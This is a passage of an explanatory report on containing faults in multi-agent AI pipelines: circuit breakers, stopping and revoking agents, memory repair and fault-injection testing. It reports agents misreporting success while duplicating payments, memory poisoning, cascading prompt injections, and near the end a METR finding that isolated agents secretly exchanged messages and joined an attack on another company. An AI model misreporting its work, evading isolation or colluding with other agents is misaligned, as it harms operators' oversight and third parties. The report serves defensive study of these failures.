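The lower tier also reduces the incentive to rush. When a complete pause is near, an agent with urgent work has reason to send its lookups immediately, which brings the pause closer. The agent loses much less by waiting if its company keeps an allowance of 25 whatever the other companies do.

Reid and colleagues also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give people and other agents time to respond. They expect this to dampen feedback loops, but that depends on how the delay works. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents decide to switch to a seller that has cut its price, and the seller raises the price again after 100 of them have switched. If all the orders take effect exactly a day later, the same surge hits the seller a day late. If each order takes effect at a random time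 during that day, and the agent checks the price again just before, only about 100 agents switch. Random timing helps here for the same reason that random waits help with retries.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on large economies of agents, treats the 2010 flash crash as a warning and proposes oversight that works as fast as the agents do. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, and a second automated layer could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence. People would review only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases. The paper also suggests a separate currency for agents, so that a crash in their market would spread less easily to the human economy.

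*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breakers more specifically. They could trip when transactions between agents rise rapidly, when one group takes an unusual share of resources, or when agents suddenly create more new tools. The system would respond by charging more for transactions or limiting the fastest agents, and in serious cases would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after an investigation had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

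These signals are much less direct than a fall in share prices. A rise in transactions could come from a runaway loop or the start of a holiday sale, and the paper gives no threshold for telling them apart. Higher charges would have little effect on an agent that ignores its costs, unless its owner had set a spending cap.

The restart rule also differs from that of exchanges, which normally reopen 15 minutes after a 7% or 13% fall whether or not anyone has explained it. Waiting for an explanation is safer if the fault would resume on restart, as it would have at Knight. But the halt then has no fixed length, so an attacker who can trigger one with a confusing anomaly could keep every participant waiting for hours. A platform could set a deadline for the investigation and then reopen at a reduced rate, with the suspected agents still suspended.

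None of these proposals appears to have been tested, even in simulation, but researchers have simulated the underlying failure. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery or pasture. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly used up the resource in most runs, although a sustainable strategy was available. A natural first experiment would be to run GovSim with and without a tiered breaker, which would also show whether agents rush when a halt is near.

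Anyone who sets a threshold for an agent market is mostly guessing until somebody runs experiments. The DeepMind researchers recognise this need. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for prototypes that start with narrow, controllable uses, and *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots on tasks such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

### Public and secret thresholds

Stock exchanges publish the exact percentage price moves that halt trading. But for shared resources, Reid and colleagues say operators must hide the trigger conditions from participants so that their agents can't exploit them. Tomašev and colleagues go further in *Distributional AGI Safety* and would withhold details of the monitoring and oversight systems from every agent in the market.

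Publishing the halt rules has practical advantages for exchanges. Thousands of shares trade on many exchanges, and firms have to program their systems to stop and restart together. The working group describes industry-wide tests four times a year, and preparations for one in 2019 revealed that exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. Secret rules would have made this mismatch harder to find. Participants in an agent market would also have trouble planning around a hidden limit or checking that the operator applied it fairly.

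Secrecy could weaken the magnet effect, since agents can't race to beat a threshold if they don't know where it is. But agents can soon find a fixed threshold if they can test it. Suppose an operator slows any agent that exceeds some limit between 1 and 1,000 calls a minute. An agent could find the limit in about ten attempts by repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range. Choosing a new limit at random each day would make what the agent learned much less useful, even if the operator published the range. A limit on the combined use of many agents is harder to discover, because no single agent controls the total.

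Whether a threshold is worth keeping secret also depends on what it measures. In the bank-account example, the breaker acts at 900 lookups a minute because the service fails above 1,000. An agent that knows this and helps keep the total at 899 is doing what the operator wants. But if the threshold is for a fraud signal, an agent that knows it can keep stealing by staying just below it, so the operator has good reason to hide the threshold.

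Reid and colleagues apply their recommendation to resource levels, where the case for secrecy is weaker. Secrecy could still help if the published threshold is too generous. For example, agents might treat a daily fishing limit as a target and slowly exhaust the fishery without ever triggering the breaker. Lowering the limit to a sustainable level would solve that problem more reliably than hiding the limit.

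An operator can also keep the thresholds secret but publish what each tier does, how long a pause can last and how to appeal. It could let an independent auditor inspect the thresholds. Participants could then rehearse a halt without knowing exactly what would trigger one.

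## Stopping, repairing and restarting a pipeline

Knight Capital's staff lost valuable time by trying to diagnose their system while it was still trading. It is safer to stop first and investigate afterwards. The order of the later steps matters too. For example, if staff restore the supplier database while the Matcher can still write to it, the Matcher may corrupt it again. A sensible order is:

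1. Halt the agents, including any that other agents have started.
2. Revoke their credentials, so that anything the halt missed can no longer act.
3. Trace what the fault touched.
4. Undo what can be undone, starting with anything that has a deadline.
5. Clean the databases, files and memories that the agents will read when they restart.
6. Restart in stages, with payments last.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for large agent systems, has a similar sequence for the first two steps. It also requires a record of how long the revocation took to spread and which actions finished before it had spread, so staff know where to start tracing. If revocation takes longer than a preset limit, a person takes over.

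### Agents that keep running after a stop

If the Matcher starts a sub-agent for each difficult invoice, stopping the Matcher may leave those sub-agents running. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background service owns every session, so agents and their sub-agents continue when the user's program disconnects. The service also queues messages for inactive agents and delivers them later. This is useful for long tasks, but a full stop has to end every session and empty the queues.

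Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator sends its sub-agents a shutdown signal when it shuts down. That fails if the orchestrator has crashed or an attacker controls it, so ordinary software should keep its own list of sub-agents and be able to stop them directly.

Programmers can also use structured concurrency, which makes a parent task wait until its child tasks have stopped and cleaned up. Ordinary cancellation only passes on a request to stop, so every layer of the program has to cooperate (Frontside, 2026). Structured concurrency can't control a sub-agent on another company's server, so that sub-agent also needs an expiry time.

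Software may report that it has stopped an agent when it hasn't. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks without involving a language model. In all six, at least one kind of tool could still complete its action after the framework had reported a cancellation. Pausing for human approval was unreliable too. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request went ahead during the pause, so a rejection would have come too late to stop them.

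Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve every action affecting the outside world. It blocked all the measured violations and added about a millisecond per write, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

Staff should therefore check the result of a stop separately for every agent, because proof that the Matcher stopped does not show whether the Payer did. Abak's individual proposal for internet standards, *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (2026), distinguishes sending a stop from receiving it, applying it and observing its effect. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes a good test for agents that run commands on a computer, which starts a real child process, sends the stop and confirms that the process no longer exists.

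A stop can also be too abrupt. If it interrupts the Payer while an order is on its way to the bank, nobody knows whether the payment went through. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes both an immediate stop and one that waits for a safe point, such as the end of a model call. If the agent doesn't reach a safe point within the time limit, the stop becomes immediate. A hijacked agent needs to be stopped immediately, without waiting for a safe point.

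### Revoking credentials

Revoking an agent's password or access token may not cancel work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task, revokes its token and detects that its process has exited. A remote worker then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

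Zhu and Wang propose giving each authorisation a version number and having the service that performs the action check it. They call this check a fence. If the invoice agents are working under version 7, staff can retire that version and tell the payment gateway to refuse any action that depends on it. In their small test suite, late actions got through when the controller only cancelled the task or only retired the authorisation centrally, but adding the fence blocked them.

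The procedure reports one of three results: stopped, not stopped or undetermined. Missing evidence counts as undetermined, so a server that doesn't answer can't make the stop look successful.

Short-lived credentials are a backup if the stop signal never arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Suppose the Payer's credential lasts ten minutes and a separate program renews it. If staff stop the renewals, the Payer can keep paying for at most ten minutes. At the usual pace, it would make about 17 more payments, worth $33,000. A one-minute credential would limit this to about two payments, but even a brief failure of the renewal program would then stop the pipeline.

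### Checkpoints and repeat-safe operations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that staff can restore after a failure. Staff need one saved before the fault. If a company keeps only the last hour's checkpoints and takes two hours to notice a problem, every copy may already be corrupt.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse what the agent has done outside its own system. An agent restored to a point just before a payment may pay again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service performs the action once for each key and returns the original result if the request is repeated.

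This protection fails if the language model generates the key. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a restored agent wrote a new reference for the same bank transfer, so the simulated bank treated the repeat as a new transfer. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, compared with none of the ten without a restore. A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used, so the service should keep its own record of used approvals.

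Checking whether a payment went through before retrying it helps, but not if the first request is still on its way. Suppose the Payer's order times out at 10:59. Staff check the account at 11:05, find no payment and send another order. The original arrives at 11:10, and the company has paid twice. At 11:05, staff can't tell whether the order is delayed or lost, so any rule that resends lost orders will also resend some delayed ones, unless there is a known limit on the delay.

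Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action, using nine recent models and six simulated services. The strongest models did so in 0.5% of runs when the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Allowing a key on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action, so staff should look for duplicates in the bank's records instead of the agents' reports.

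Ordinary software can create the key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes it from selected input fields and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. The invoice company would do better to use a reference number assigned when the email arrives, because a repaired Extractor may read different fields from the same invoice. It should also keep the keys for much longer than a day.

### Undoing completed steps with sagas

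Some actions can't be erased, but a later action can partly make up for them. A saga pairs each step $T_i$ with a compensating action $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\ C_{j-2},\ \dots,\ C_1.$$

For a trip, the steps might be booking a flight, then a hotel, then a train. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. This may not fully restore the original state, since the airline may charge a cancellation fee.

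Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted this method for language-model agents. Their design stores three kinds of records outside the agents:

- the current data, such as the bookings
- a log of each operation, including its inputs, its results, the reasons for it and how to reverse it
- a graph of which operations depend on which others

After a failure, the system follows the graph to find what it must reverse. Separate validation agents, which see only a small part of the context, check the work against the original constraints.

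The March 2025 evaluation used four planning problems and four language models. In one problem, an accident tripled travel times near an airport while a driver was collecting wedding guests. DeepSeek R1 sent the driver to the airport at 1:00 p.m., although he had already been there at 12:40. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent this kind of error by treating completed actions as fixed.

The results are weak evidence that the design works. Chang and Geng discuss individual cases and give no failure rates. They say only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible and don't print any schedule that SagaLLM produced after the accident. The tests involved schedules, so they don't show whether agents can reliably reverse real bookings or payments.

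In the invoice pipeline, the compensating action for a database change is to restore the old value, and for a payment it is to cancel the order or ask for the money back. But a saga starts reversing its steps only when one of them fails. A wrong account number causes no error, so a check or a person has to start the reversal.

### Why a restart can bring the fault back

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, popularised the idea of letting a faulty process crash and restarting it from a clean state. A small program called a supervisor restarts the process, up to a limit such as three times in ten minutes. If the process crashes again within that time, the supervisor shuts down everything it manages and passes the problem to the supervisor above it. A supervisor can also restart a failed process together with those that started after it. In that case,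 if the Matcher crashed, the Approver and Payer would restart too, while the Reader and Extractor carried on.

Restarting an agent works well when the fault was in state that the restart clears, but the agent's long-term memory and shared files survive. Suppose the Matcher keeps notes between invoices and has wrongly recorded that a supplier now uses the courier's account. Staff correct the database and restart the Matcher, but it reads its note, treats the corrected entry as out of date and changes it back. The restart limit won't help, because nothing crashes.

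Deleting the original note may not be enough either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one item can leave copies in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. Staff need a record that traces each memory and action to the earlier ones it came from.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, used such records to repair agents automatically. Once someone has identified the faulty memory, their program traces everything that depended on it, keeps the memories that have independent support and disables the rest. It then reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer. The program kept all the sound memories and produced the right answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair.

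But the error came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% with the language-model judge. The judge reran more of the work, which probably removed more of the error's traces. A correct answer immediately after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean, and tests of the repair should include later tasks that use the memory.

Planted memories are hard to recognise by their content. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory store. Using origin labels to delete everything from untrusted sources had the best recovery score, 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. No automatic method could safely remove a malicious instruction embedded in a useful memory from a trusted source, so those entries need human review.

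For the invoice company, the easiest solution is still not to let agents keep notes between invoices. The company would then mainly need to clean the supplier database.

### The invoice pipeline stops at 11:00

Suppose the pipeline still has its original design and its working day starts at 08:00. A software update at 09:00 makes the Extractor copy the wrong account number from one invoice in five, and the Matcher writes each wrong number into the database. A clerk notices at 11:00 and stops the whole pipeline. About 200 invoices, worth $400,000 in total, have arrived since the update, and around 40 of them have the wrong account number.

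Staff have to trace all 200 invoices because they don't yet know which are wrong. Even an invoice the Extractor read correctly may have been paid to the wrong account if the Payer took the account number from a corrupted entry. Staff should also trace the few invoices already in progress at 09:00.

Which payments the company can recover depends on the bank. If the bank sends the company's payments at 10:00 and noon and each invoice takes three minutes to process, the position at 11:00 is roughly as follows.

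| Where the invoice is | Invoices | Probably wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at 10:00 | 95 | 19 | Ask the bank to request the money back |
| Waiting for the noon payment run | 100 | 20 | Cancel the order before noon |
| Still in the pipeline | 5 | 1 | Start again from the original email |

Staff should deal with the noon payments first because they can still stop them. Ordinary software can compare the account numbers on these payments with a copy of the database from before 09:00 and cancel any payment whose number differs. If staff suspect that the amounts are wrong too, they should cancel the whole run. That delays about 80 good payments but keeps $40,000 from going to the wrong accounts. The $38,000 sent at 10:00 may not be recoverable.

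Staff can restore only the account numbers that the Matcher changed, since restoring the entire database to its 09:00 state would also erase any genuine changes made since then. They can then rerun the 200 invoices through the previous version of the Extractor with the Payer disconnected. About two of the invoices probably mention a real new account. A clerk phones the suppliers whose account numbers still differ from the database, which takes about half an hour.

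The suppliers who missed out still need their money, but staff can't reuse the original idempotency key to pay them. The bank has already made a payment under that key and would treat the correct one as a repeat. Staff should issue a new key for each correction and link it to the old one, so that nobody can correct the same payment twice.

Before payments resume, the company should require that:

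- the payment gateway refuses a test order made with the old credentials
- every changed account number matches either the 09:00 copy or a change that a clerk has confirmed
- every payment since 09:00 matches one invoice, or staff have listed it for recovery
- the Extractor reads all 200 invoices correctly, judged against answers that clerks have checked

An Extractor that still misread 2% of invoices would have only a $0.98^{200}$, or about 2%, chance of passing the last test.

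Suppose the pipeline passes its tests at 15:00, with about 400 invoices waiting and 100 more arriving every hour. If the Payer keeps its limit of 120 payments an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour. New invoices stop at 18:00, so the Payer could clear the rest by about 21:00 if it kept running. Raising the limit would be faster, but it would also allow larger losses when the repair has had the least testing.

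### Reduced operation and controls that fail

The company could keep part of the pipeline running during the repair. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends designing agents so that some functions continue when others fail. The Reader could still collect invoices, since it can't move money. Staff could also pay urgent invoices themselves, using account numbers from the old copy of the database. Continuing with the agents is reasonable only if staff know which parts are healthy, which they probably don't at 11:00.

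The company also has to decide in advance whether a control that breaks should block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). The Centre recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. It is easy to build a control that fails open by accident. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends failing closed, but the sample code lets the agent run if the stop setting is missing.

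Payments should fail closed, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. An attacker could then delay payments by crashing the control, so staff need a manual way to make urgent ones. Failing open makes more sense when stopping is the greater danger, as it might be for an agent that passes on hospital alarms.

An automatic restart is fine for a Reader that crashed while converting an attachment, because the Reader has changed nothing outside the pipeline. After wrong payments or a suspected attack, a person should approve the restart, because the software that failed to detect the fault may also fail to detect that it is still there.

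### How much reviewers can check

Manual approval during a restart is useful only if reviewers have time to check what they approve. Releasing all 100 invoices an hour by hand would occupy five clerks. Two clerks could keep up only by spending 72 seconds on each invoice, and the checks would then get worse without any backlog to reveal it.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When the work exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They suggest tracking the length of the queue, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agents. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse its work.

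Planting errors is a more direct way to measure whether the checks work. Staff add invoices with known mistakes to the normal queue and count how many the clerks catch. Ordinary software must block payment of these invoices even if a clerk approves them. If the clerks catch 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%.

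Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing this result with what reviewers catch when they have enough time. If the clerks find 95% of the errors without time pressure and 75% in a normal shift, a lighter workload would probably help. If they find 75% either way, they need better information, such as the original invoice next to the extracted fields.

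## Testing whether the controls contain a fault

Engineers can also test software controls by planting errors and counting how many the controls catch, as with the clerks. In this method, called fault injection, they deliberately introduce a fault and record how the system responds. Netflix made the practice famous by switching off servers in its own live service, which it called chaos engineering.

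When Netflix engineers switched off a server, they could see whether films kept playing. An agent pipeline can keep running while producing wrong answers, so testers also have to check its results. A guide from tianpan.co (2026) suggests checking whether an agent reported the failure, skipped steps or invented data to fill a gap.

### A test for the invoice pipeline

The invoice company can run a copy of the pipeline on recorded invoices, with a simulated bank and a copy of the supplier database. It shouldn't follow Netflix in testing on its live system, because a planted account number could send real money to a stranger. Staff first record how often the copied pipeline normally pays the right amount to the right account, how many model calls it makes, and how much both figures vary between runs.

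They then plant one fault in one place, such as a handoff, a tool's reply or a memory store. For example, a small program could put a made-up account number in place of the one the Extractor sends to the Matcher. No supplier has the made-up number, so software can search for it in every later message, database entry and payment order. The control under test could be the checker that sees the invoice and the extracted fields and answers only "match" or "no match". The test needs four sets of runs.

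| Planted fault | Checker | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|
| No | Off | Normal behaviour |
| No | On | False stops and lost task success |
| Yes | Off | How far the fault spreads without the checker |
| Yes | On | How far it spreads with the checker |

Staff should include the third set, because otherwise the checker would get credit for stopping faults that would have died out anyway. They should also confirm that each fault reached its target. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 faults in agents' messages, but 318 never reached their target because the run ended first. They left those runs out of the analysis.

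For each run with a fault, staff record the share of later agents that used the false number, the harmful actions completed (including payments and database changes), and the time until the last of those actions. The time of the alarm is a poor substitute for the time of the last harmful action, since tools can keep working after software reports a stop. In the clean runs, a false stop is any good invoice that the checker holds, and lost task success is the drop in the share of invoices that the pipeline handles correctly.

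Staff should plant the fault at each handoff in turn, because its effect can depend on where it occurs. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on website administration, agents in a chain still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing a tool result, because they could often look the information up again. They never succeeded when the last handoff of evidence went missing.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that plants faults in agents' messages, model calls and tool calls, and keeps matching records of the normal and faulty runs. Users have to compare the records themselves. The tool can't yet plant faults in memory, but this is among the planned additions.

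### How many runs a claim needs

A model-based checker can give different results for the same invoice on different runs, so one successful test is weak evidence that it works reliably. Reid and colleagues note that in many settings, succeeding consistently across repeated trials matters more than being able to succeed at all.

Call a fault that gets past the checker an escape, and let $p$ be the true share of faults that escape. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

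$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three in statistics, the true escape rate could still be about 3% after 100 runs without an escape. If the pipeline misreads ten invoices each working day, a 3% escape rate means a wrong payment roughly every three working days, while a 0.1% rate means one every 100.

To claim an escape rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 runs if no faults escape, about 4,700 if one does, and about 6,300 if two do. Staff should set the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad checker.

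The checker also has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. With a true escape rate of 0.05%, it would get through 3,000 runs without an escape only 22% of the time. With a rate of 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

The test could run in one night on 3,000 invoices, the number the company receives in three days. The company's logs already contain what the Extractor sent for each invoice, so the test can start at that handoff. The last three agents normally make 18 model calls per invoice, and the checker adds one. At the provider's limit of 100 calls a minute, 3,000 runs take less than ten hours.

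Running a few invoices many times is a poor shortcut. An invoice that fools the checker once will probably fool it again, so repeated runs of it carry less information than runs of different invoices. If $r$ is the correlation between runs of the same invoice and each invoice runs $m$ times, $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, running 300 invoices ten times each is worth about 545 independent runs, which supports a claim of only about 0.55%. Zhou and colleagues ran every combination three times, and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

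Measuring lost task success can take nearly as many runs. If the pipeline handles 95% of clean invoices correctly without the checker and 93% with it, the company needs about 2,200 runs with the checker and 2,200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the same invoices both ways reduces that number.

Ordinary software needs fewer repeats, because a rule that compares two account numbers gives the same answer every time. Testers should focus on trying different kinds of input and different routes around the rule. A circuit breaker is also ordinary software, but it reacts to a sequence of invoices. Staff can record the checker's alarms once and replay thousands of sequences through the breaker without any model calls.

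Even 3,000 perfect runs are evidence only about the kind of fault staff planted. If every run uses a false account number, the result doesn't show how well the checker catches false amounts.

### What MAS-FIRE found

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest set of planted faults, with 15 types. It tests how well existing agent systems survive them with only their built-in defences.

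| Where the fault is | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that no agent can carry out; missing essential information |
| Memory | Forgotten messages; more text than the model can handle |
| Reasoning | Invented facts |
| Tool use | The wrong tool; wrong values; a badly formatted call |
| Roles | A confused role; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| Task instructions | Contradictory requirements; vague requirements |
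| Messages | Endless loops; floods of duplicates; messages to the wrong agents |

The researchers planted these faults by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or redirecting messages. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the faults that had to sound plausible.

The experiments covered three systems, each tested with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT, whose agents pass work down a chain and share a pool of messages, received 164 programming tasks. Camel, in which two agents talk to each other, received 251 shopping tasks on a simulated website. Table-Critic, in which one agent judges each answer and can send it back for correction, answered 400 questions about tables.

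The main measure, the robustness score, is the share of tasks that the system still solves with a planted fault, counting only tasks it solved without one. In the table, the first figure is for DeepSeek-V3 and the second is for GPT-5. A dash means the researchers didn't plant that fault in that system.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 44%, 56% | – | Both over 89% |
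| Invented facts | 23%, 45% | 71%, 61% | – |
| Confused role | 24%, 32% | 70%, 61% | 91%, 79% |
| Order to trust blindly | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 71%, 6% |
| Contradictory requirements | 14%, 12% | 12%, 13% | 17%, 17% |
| Vague requirements | 0%, 2% | 2%, 5% | 22%, 41% |
| Message faults | Both over 93% | – | – |

Table-Critic usually recovered best, probably because its judge can return bad work. MetaGPT's chain had no such step, so a bad plan often ruined everything after it. But its agents could find information missing from a message in their shared pool, and it kept a score of over 90% for that fault, compared with about 67% for Camel. Simple rules in MetaGPT's code filtered out every message fault without relying on a model's judgement.

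MetaGPT corrected every wrong tool choice that it responded to, but only 72% to 78% of those tasks succeeded. A test that counts corrected faults would therefore overstate how well the system contained them.

GPT-5, the stronger model, handled invented facts and impossible plans in MetaGPT better than DeepSeek-V3, but did much worse when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent blindly. GPT-5 generally obeyed and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. A more obedient model could weaken a control that depends on the model questioning its instructions.

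Some of the low scores are weak evidence of poor containment. If a fault changes "sort by revenue" to "organise the data appropriately", no agent can know what the user wanted without asking, and some of the systems had no way to ask.

Chance may also have lowered the scores. Jia and colleagues ran each task once without a fault and once with each fault. Camel with GPT-5 solved only 38% of its tasks in the clean runs. Some of those successes may have been lucky, and it might have failed a few of those tasks in a second clean run. It scored between 61% and 71% under three quite different faults (missing information, invented facts and confused roles). A second set of clean runs would have shown how much of that loss the faults caused.

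### The same tasks in different layouts

Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a correction loop neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear designs to collapse. But they tested each design on a different kind of task, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same 100 tasks in three layouts, using three smaller or cheaper models. The tasks included shopping, office work and programming. Across all the faults, a plain chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs, a supervisor with a worker in 3.2%, and a layout they call "flat" in 53.0%. The flat layout adds a second route to the chain that takes the worker's evidence directly to the final decision.

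The second route copied the evidence before the point where most of the faults occurred, so this advantage was largely built into the test. When a fault occurred before the routes split, the flat layout was less than one percentage point better. The very low scores in the other layouts are also partly due to strict marking, which counted some tasks as failures when the answer was right but the supporting evidence was missing.

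A label such as "hierarchical" is a poor guide to whether a layout will contain a fault, just as "decentralised" was a poor guide to how far one would spread. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that a hierarchical layout lost only 5.5% of its performance when some agents made planted mistakes, while two other layouts lost 10.5% and 23.7%. In that hierarchical layout, two agents under a leader could also talk to each other, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had just one worker and one route for the evidence.

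On the same set of faults, switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

About a fifth of the failures that Zhou and colleagues could classify gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76% when part of a message was missing but the rest was readable. In the invoice pipeline, a schema that requires all four fields would catch many such faults.

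They also tested two protections directly. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and collects it again if it isn't. Of 106 failures in unprotected runs, the first protection rescued 68% and the second the remaining 32%; no failure was rescued by both. Together, the protections raised success to 100% under all five kinds of fault in that test.

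In a chain, the two protections rescued all 18 runs when only the first handoff was faulty, but none of 18 when the same fault also affected the replacement evidence. With only 18 runs, even the perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

The same study shows why testers should check the intermediate steps of successful runs as well as the final result. In one set of tests, every unprotected run in the flat layout ended correctly, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence along the way.

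### Attacks that spread between agents

Security researchers have built separate tests for malicious instructions. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) defines "agent cascading injection" as an attack in which a malicious input to one agent compromises others that trust its output, and outlines a method for testing systems against it.

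*TAMAS* (2025) contains 300 attack scenarios of six types and 100 harmless ones, across five fields of work. It uses two agent frameworks and three ways of arranging the agents, and its main finding is that these systems are highly vulnerable. Testers can also use the harmless scenarios to count false stops, but a control that stops none of the 100 could still have a false-stop rate of 3%.

*ACIArena* (2026) focuses on injections that pass from agent to agent. Its main practical advantage is that users can add their own systems, attacks and defences, so the invoice company could add a copy of its pipeline and run the same attacks with and without a control.

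### What researchers have tested directly

Research on the three main controls has mostly tested them under narrow conditions. The table lists some of the more direct experiments.

| Control | What researchers tested | What the experiment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Multi-CaMeL's separate channels for instructions and data, under attack | Agents that share a memory or talk as equals |
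| Circuit breakers | *Maat*'s breaker, on a healthy pipeline and on an agent that kept failing | Agents that are wrong only some of the time |
| Rate limits | Zhang and Wang's retry budget, on an overloaded model-serving engine | Limits on payments or other actions by a faulty agent |

The *HiveMind* tests couldn't separate out the breaker's effect. Venkatesh and colleagues measured how quickly CASPIAN detects a cascade, but a breaker must also respond to it. The tests of Xie and colleagues' screening layer and Zhou and colleagues' two protections come closer to a full comparison with and without a control, but these controls act on the content or delivery of messages.

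The invoice company would learn the most by planting wrong account numbers, running the pipeline with and without its breaker and payment limits, and counting the wrong payments. None of these studies ran an equivalent experiment. Meiklejohn's (2026) review of the field, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists gates, recovery procedures and long-term records of failures among the things still missing.

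### What operators of large teams report

Companies that run many agents have useful experience, but it rarely includes a comparison group. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Earlier, when the company put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

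For the larger team, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine without internet access. A gateway carried all traffic to the model and to a shared database and file store. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

This is good practical evidence that separate machines prevent agents from exhausting one another's resources. It is weaker evidence that they contain wrong content, which could still have spread through the shared database. A computer also checked every proof, so a false one couldn't pass as correct, and the invoice company has no check that reliable. The aim was to find out whether the team could finish the proof, so its success doesn't show how well the safeguards would contain a planted fault.

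Isolation can also fail in operation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be separate had worked out how to exchange messages, and that hundreds of them then joined an attack on another company.

Tests also go out of date as companies give agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have refused a year earlier. An escape rate of 0.1% is much worse once the Payer can send $100,000 instead of $10,000, so the invoice company should repeat its test whenever permissions change.

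### Why a good result may not last

Most published experiments use short, simulated tasks, so they can miss faults that build up over weeks in a database or an agent's memory. They also rarely include the month-end rush or a supplier that redesigns its invoices. The invoice company can partly correct for this by testing on its own records, including those from unusual days.

Many of the models are also out of date or smaller than the ones a company would choose. Newer models may repair more errors, but the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 show that a stronger model can also make a particular fault worse. Testing therefore needs to be repeated when the model changes.

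Planted faults differ from natural ones. According to Meiklejohn, the most common failures in MAST were repeating steps, acting against the agent's own reasoning and not realising the task was finished. *MAS-FIRE* has no exact equivalent for any of these, although its message loops resemble the first. A random false account number may also be too easy for a checker to catch, so staff should include real misreadings from past records.

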